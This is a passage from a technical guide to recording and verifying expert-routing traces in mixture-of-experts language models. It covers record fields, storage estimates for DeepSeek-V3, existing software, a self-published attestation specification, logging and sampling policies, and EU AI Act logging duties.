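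Trusted hardware could supply evidence that a rerun can't. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they loaded, using a key that the machine's owner can't read. If the protected program includes the weights, the sampler and the capture code, its signature can tie the prompt, the answer and the trace to one run. The provider could no longer fake a trace by passing finished text through the model, because the approved program would sign only text that it had sampled itself. The verifier would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. If the capture code recorded wrong entries, the processor would still sign them.

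## Which fields a usable routing record needs

A verifier may be unable to use a routing trace even if the provider committed to it, kept it and handed over all of it. Expert identifiers are meaningless without the model they belong to, and the verifier can't rerun that model without the tokens and settings. Most of this information is already on the provider's servers and takes far less space than the trace, so the main work is saving it all together at the time of the run.

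| Field | How often | Question | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request number, start and end time | Once per run | Which run is this? | Nobody can match the record to a particular answer |
| Token identifiers with positions | Per token | What did the model read and write? | The verifier has to turn displayed text back into tokens and may get different ones |
| Layer and logical expert identifiers | Per token and layer | Which experts did the router select? | A recomputation may swap experts where scores were close |
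| Gate weights | Per token and layer | In what proportions did the layer mix the experts' outputs? | The identifiers alone don't determine the layer's output |
| Router margin | Per token and layer | How close was the choice? | The verifier has to estimate from a rerun which changes rounding could explain |
| Status of each entry | Per token, or per token and layer | Did the choice come from this run, and did the expert process the token? | Cached, rerouted, dropped and missing entries can look like ordinary ones |
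| Probability of each written token | Per token | Does a rerun reproduce the original? | The verifier has no original probabilities to compare with the rerun's |
| Hashes of weights, router biases and tokenizer | Once per run | Which model ran? | A harmless difference between versions can look like fraud |
| Selection rule | Once per run | How did the router turn scores into choices? | The right weights can still give the wrong experts |
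| Number formats, software, hardware, parallel layout | Once per run | What arithmetic did the run use? | The verifier can't match the rounding or judge how many flips to expect |
| Sampling settings and seed | Once per run | Why this token and not another likely one? | The verifier can't repeat the random draw |
| Commitment | Once per run | Has anyone changed the record since? | The provider can replace the record after a dispute begins |

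### Positions and missing entries

Every row needs a position number, even though the order of the rows implies it, because misplaced rows are hard to notice. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes an early version of its replay code that gave each token the experts chosen for its neighbour. The recomputed probabilities matched the original ones less well than with no replay, but the system seemed to run normally. The developers could detect the error only by comparing the replayed experts with the model's own current choices.

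The same developers found that their capture code had saved routing choices for only 24% of tokens and missed more tokens as the text grew longer. A record should include both the number of saved rows and the number of tokens processed, because comparing them would have exposed this problem immediately.

*T1* (2026), on training an agent that works in a computer terminal, describes a stricter system that aborts a run if its trace is missing. The one exception is when the software repairs the join between two turns. Some positions may then have no captured expert choices, so the system copies the experts from the position before. This affects at most 0.003% of positions, and it is harmless for training because training ignores those positions. In a forensic record, though, each copied entry would be an invented one that looks exactly like a real one.

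The status field needs separate values for entries that the run computed, took from a cache, recomputed after an interruption, filled in or lost. One byte per token is enough for these. If the model has a capacity limit, the record also needs a flag for each selected expert to mark whether the token kept its place, because a token can lose its place at one layer and keep it at the next. Another field should record whether the whole trace comes from generation or from a later pass over the text, since training systems save both kinds.

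### Identifying the model and its routing rule

The record should state whether its layer numbers include layers without experts. Shen and colleagues don't count those layers. The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 have no experts, so its fourth layer would be the first in their numbering.

A routing record needs the version of the weights as well as the model's name, because a provider may run several versions at once. *Miles v0.1* checks that all its dedicated evaluation servers hold the expected version before they evaluate a model, since a server with older weights could otherwise contribute to a score unnoticed. Forcing the model to use the recorded experts doesn't make up for loading the wrong version, because the experts' own weights may still differ, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes. If the weights can change partway through an answer, the record needs a version number for each stretch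 of tokens.

Even the right weights don't fully determine which experts are selected. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that deliberately varies the expert choices while it generates text, so a verifier who applied ordinary top-$k$ selection could get different experts. A provider is unlikely to do this for its customers, but the record should still include a line stating the selection rule, along with the balancing bias, any node limit and the rule for exact ties.

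### The same experts with different gate weights

Suppose the router selects experts 5 and 9 at the last layer of a model. To keep the example small, let each expert output two numbers, which the model adds to the logits for "40" and "10". Expert 5 outputs $(2,0)$ and expert 9 outputs $(0,2)$. Two pairs of gate weights give different results:

$$0.7\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(0,2) = (1.4,\;0.6)$$
$$0.3\,(2,0) + 0.7\,(0,2) = (0.6,\;1.4)$$

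If the rest of the model favours neither dose, the first pair makes "40" about 2.2 times as likely as "10", and the second pair reverses that ratio. The trace contains experts 5 and 9 in both cases.

Saving the expert identifiers in order of score wouldn't solve this. The order would usually show which expert had the larger gate weight, but not how much larger it was. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the two doses would be much closer. Under a balancing bias, the highest-ranked expert may not even have the largest gate weight.

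Gate weights matter most when nobody outside the provider can rerun the model. A verifier who has the tokens and the model's weights can recompute the gate weights during replay, usually with a small error, so a provider short of storage can leave them out of the record.

The router margin takes less space because it is only one number per layer. For a router with balancing biases, the capture code should calculate the margin from the biased totals. It should also subtract before rounding, because scores of 0.4003 and 0.4001 round to the same number in BF16 and would give a margin of zero.

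### What existing software saves

vLLM supplies very little of this list. Release 0.21 returns its two arrays of expert identifiers, with −1 for cached positions, but no gate weights, margins, hashes or commitment. A caller who uses the web interface receives the identifiers as numbers written out in text. For DeepSeek-V3, that would take about 1.8 kilobytes per token, nearly twice the size of the 16-bit array.

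*Miles v0.1* comes closer to a usable record, because its server saves the probabilities of the generated tokens along with the token and expert identifiers. An operator who also kept the weights and settings would have enough for a good replay. Washbourne and colleagues also pack the expert identifiers into the same batch as the tokens, which makes it harder to lose one without the other.

### Fields's specification

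Ryan Fields's *MoE Routing Attestation Specification*, self-published in February 2026, is the closest thing to a published format for routing evidence. It uses the formal language of internet standards, but no standards body appears to be behind it. It defines three levels, each including the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Routing log | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | Describe the router and its number formats, use no random routing, drop no tokens, report how often each expert is used |
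| C1 | At least 1% of tokens | Disclose the router biases and which GPU holds each expert, report unusual expert use |
| C2 | Every token at every layer | Make the same choices whatever else is in the batch, log the choice of nodes, commit to the log |

At C1, each sampled entry contains the token's position, the layer, the selected experts and their gate weights. Where relevant, it also records whether a tie-breaking rule applied and whether a capacity limit sent the token elsewhere. The full schema has 12 fields, but Fields withholds it from the public version, along with the file format, storage estimates and detailed benchmarks. The licence also forbids changing the schemas without written consent. Developers therefore can't build a compatible log from the public text or freely adapt the parts it includes.

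Some of the requirements in Fields are still worth copying. Fields requires a record to state the number format separately for the router's scores, the gate weights, the selection step and the experts. This is more useful than a single label such as "BF16", because some systems run the router at higher precision than the rest of the model. The suggested rule for exact ties, choosing the lowest-numbered expert, is also simple and easy to check.

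C1's formula for DeepSeek-V3 wrongly adds the balancing bias before the sigmoid instead of after it, which can change which experts are selected. C1 also requires new evidence before service resumes whenever an expert moves to another GPU. DeepSeek's deployment can rearrange its duplicate experts every ten minutes, so saving each layout once and putting its version number in the record would be more practical. The public text doesn't require token identifiers or a sampling seed, though another document in the series might.

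### Storage for DeepSeek-V3

A DeepSeek-V3 trace holds eight expert identifiers for each of 58 layers, or 464 per token, which take 928 bytes at 16 bits each. Eight-bit identifiers would halve this to 464 bytes, but the model's 256 experts use all 256 values, so the status field becomes essential for marking missing entries. A model such as Kimi K3, with 896 experts, needs at least ten bits per identifier.

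Since the order of the eight experts doesn't matter, a provider could number every possible set of eight and save only the set's number. This needs

$$\log_2\binom{256}{8} \approx \log_2(4.1\times10^{14}) \approx 48.54 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{58 \times 48.54}{8} \approx 352 \text{ bytes}$$

per token. It is the minimum for a fixed-length code that allows every set. DeepSeek-V3's node limit rules out more than four-fifths of the sets, which would lower the figure to about 334 bytes. Giving common sets shorter codes could save more. Nuriyev and Kulp's counts for gpt-oss-20b imply a saving of about 43% from this, though DeepSeek-V3 may differ.

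Gate weights add more to the record's size than the expert identifiers do. *Grouter* (2026), a paper on speeding up training by choosing experts in advance, describes a format that uses one byte for each identifier and two for its score. The table applies these sizes to DeepSeek-V3 and adds two bytes per layer for the margin.

| Saved data | Bytes per token | Request of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
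| Identifiers, numbered as sets | 352 | 1.4 MB |
| Identifiers, 8 bits | 464 | 1.9 MB |
| Identifiers, 16 bits | 928 | 3.8 MB |
| 8-bit identifiers and gate weights | 1,392 | 5.7 MB |
| 8-bit identifiers, gate weights and margins | 1,508 | 6.2 MB |

Going from 464 to 352 bytes saves half a megabyte per request but makes the file harder to read and easier to misinterpret. For most providers, plain 8-bit or 16-bit identifiers with ordinary lossless compression would be better.

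### Copying and moving traces

Training systems often use more space than they need. *Miles v0.1* uses 32 bits per identifier, which comes to about 60 MB for a 32,000-token sequence in a model with 60 expert layers and $k = 8$. Its developers found that replaying such traces adds little overhead, but carrying them adds a lot because each trace has to stay in memory and move with its text. Their own reference run doesn't use replay. *T1* also describes 32-bit identifiers, at 1,536 bytes per token, and reports that capture slowed generation by less than 3%.

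Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, compare a training method that needs no routing traces with two that do. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 512 responses, reserving space for 18,432 tokens for each response and its prompt. One copy of a batch's expert identifiers takes 3.4 GiB at 8 bits per identifier and 13.5 GiB at 32 bits. Responses averaged about 9,000 tokens, so roughly half of this space was padding, which an archive could omit.

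The reported figures imply that the process that coordinates training used about 4.4 times as much memory with 8-bit traces as with none, and about 14 times as much with 32-bit traces. Li and colleagues caution that these totals include temporary copies and other buffers as well as the stored traces. Still, the process used about three times as much memory with 32-bit traces as with 8-bit ones, which is close enough to the fourfold difference in trace size to suggest that the traces account for much of the increase.

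A provider can avoid most of this overhead by shrinking the identifiers before copying them and by writing each finished request to disk. Sending traces directly between GPUs also helps. Zhang and colleagues kept the slowdown from replay small this way, avoiding Python's general-purpose serialization and repeated copying through main memory.

### Logging everything, sampling or recomputing

Suppose a provider uses DeepSeek-V3 to serve a million 4,096-token requests a day and keeps its records for 90 days. The token identifiers take up about 1.5 TB under any policy. The expert identifiers and gate weights add the following.

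| Policy | Added data | What a verifier can do in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Log every token | 513 TB | Replay any answer with its original experts |
| Log 1% of tokens | 5.1 TB | Check a few isolated choices in any answer |
| Log 1% of requests in full | 5.1 TB | Replay one answer in a hundred with its original experts |
| Recompute on demand | None | Rerun any answer, perhaps with some different experts |

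Logging everything is practical at this scale, since 513 TB fits on 26 disks of 20 TB each, before backups. Leaving out the gate weights would cut the total to 171 TB.

Sampling individual tokens is little use in a dispute. In the drug example, the log has only a 1% chance of containing the row just before the dose, and a replay would have to let the router choose the experts for the other 99% of tokens. Sampling does suit the monitoring that C1 requires. Fields recommends an alert when an expert receives less than 1% of an even share of tokens or more than ten times an even share, and a small sample of a busy service is enough to detect either.

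Fields also requires a reproducible sampling rule, such as logging every hundredth token, rather than random sampling. Anyone can then easily check that the log has the right number of entries, but the provider also knows in advance which tokens nobody will examine. If a provider may be dishonest, it should commit to the full trace first, and someone else should then pick the rows to inspect. The provider would have to keep the full trace until the rows were picked.

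Sampling whole requests takes the same space and produces complete traces. The provider and an outside reviewer could use these traces to measure how much honest runs differ, which is the figure a verifier needs most and usually doesn't have.

Recomputing on demand requires the provider to keep every version of the weights. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take about 671 GB at 8 bits each, only as much as three hours of full logs for this service. Keeping the old software and the right type of GPU working may be harder than storing the weights. Without them, a verifier has to accept more routing flips.

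C2 requires both a full log and routing that doesn't depend on the batch, which Fields estimates would lower throughput by 30–40%. With such routing, the log would mainly help if the hardware was no longer available or a fault had affected the original run. A provider that can do only one of the two should probably save full traces, which add far less overhead, and keep the weights and tokens so that a verifier can use the traces.

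For regulated services, Fields recommends keeping full logs for at least 90 days. To protect privacy, the provider should delete a trace when it deletes the tokens, but it can keep the commitment longer if it added random numbers before hashing. A user who saved the whole record could then prove that it matches the commitment.

### Legal logging duties

The EU AI Act doesn't require this level of detail. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it doesn't mention expert choices or other internal computation. Its most specific list is for remote biometric identification systems and covers the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Under Article 19, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least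 six months, longer than the 90 days that Fields recommends. No logging standard appears to require expert identifiers either, but ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, so providers should check the final text.

### A minimal and a full record

A minimal record should let a verifier identify the run, replay it and detect later changes. A full record also helps the verifier judge close routing choices and match the arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3, the minimal version takes about 470 bytes per token and the full version about 1,520.

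The examples below show the toy model reading "The cat" and writing "sat". The entry for "The" came from a cache, and "sat" has no expert choices because it is the last token. The token numbers, hashes and settings are invented.

| Field | Minimal record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 5127, 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | No. 5127, 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:08 UTC |
| Tokens by position | 1: 791; 2: 8415; 3: 7731 | Prompt 1: 791; 2: 8415. Generated 3: 7731 |
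| Experts at layers 1 and 2 | 1: [1,3], [2,4]; 2: [2,3], [1,3] | 1: [1,3], [2,4]; 2: [2,3], [1,3] |
| Gate weights | Not saved | 1: [0.54, 0.46], [0.40, 0.60]; 2: [0.67, 0.33], [0.53, 0.47] |
| Router margins | Not saved | 1: 0.40, 0.30; 2: 0.05, 0.15 |
| Status | 1: cached; 2: computed; 3: not processed | 1: cached from request 5093; 2: computed, none dropped; 3: not processed |
| Probability of written token | Not saved | 3: 0.41 |
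| Model | One hash for weights, biases and tokenizer: 9f2c… | Weights 71d0…; biases e83a…; tokenizer 05bc… |
| Selection rule | Top 2 by score, no bias | Top 2 by score, no bias; lowest number wins ties; gate weights sum to one |
| Arithmetic | BF16, server build 4.2, one H200 | Router 32-bit, experts BF16; server build 4.2 with saved settings; one H200, layout version 12 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, seed 88213 | Temperature 1.0, no cut-off on unlikely tokens, seed 88213, noise method 2 |
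| Commitment | Root 4be1…, sent to the user | Root c07f…, sent to the user and an outside timestamp service |
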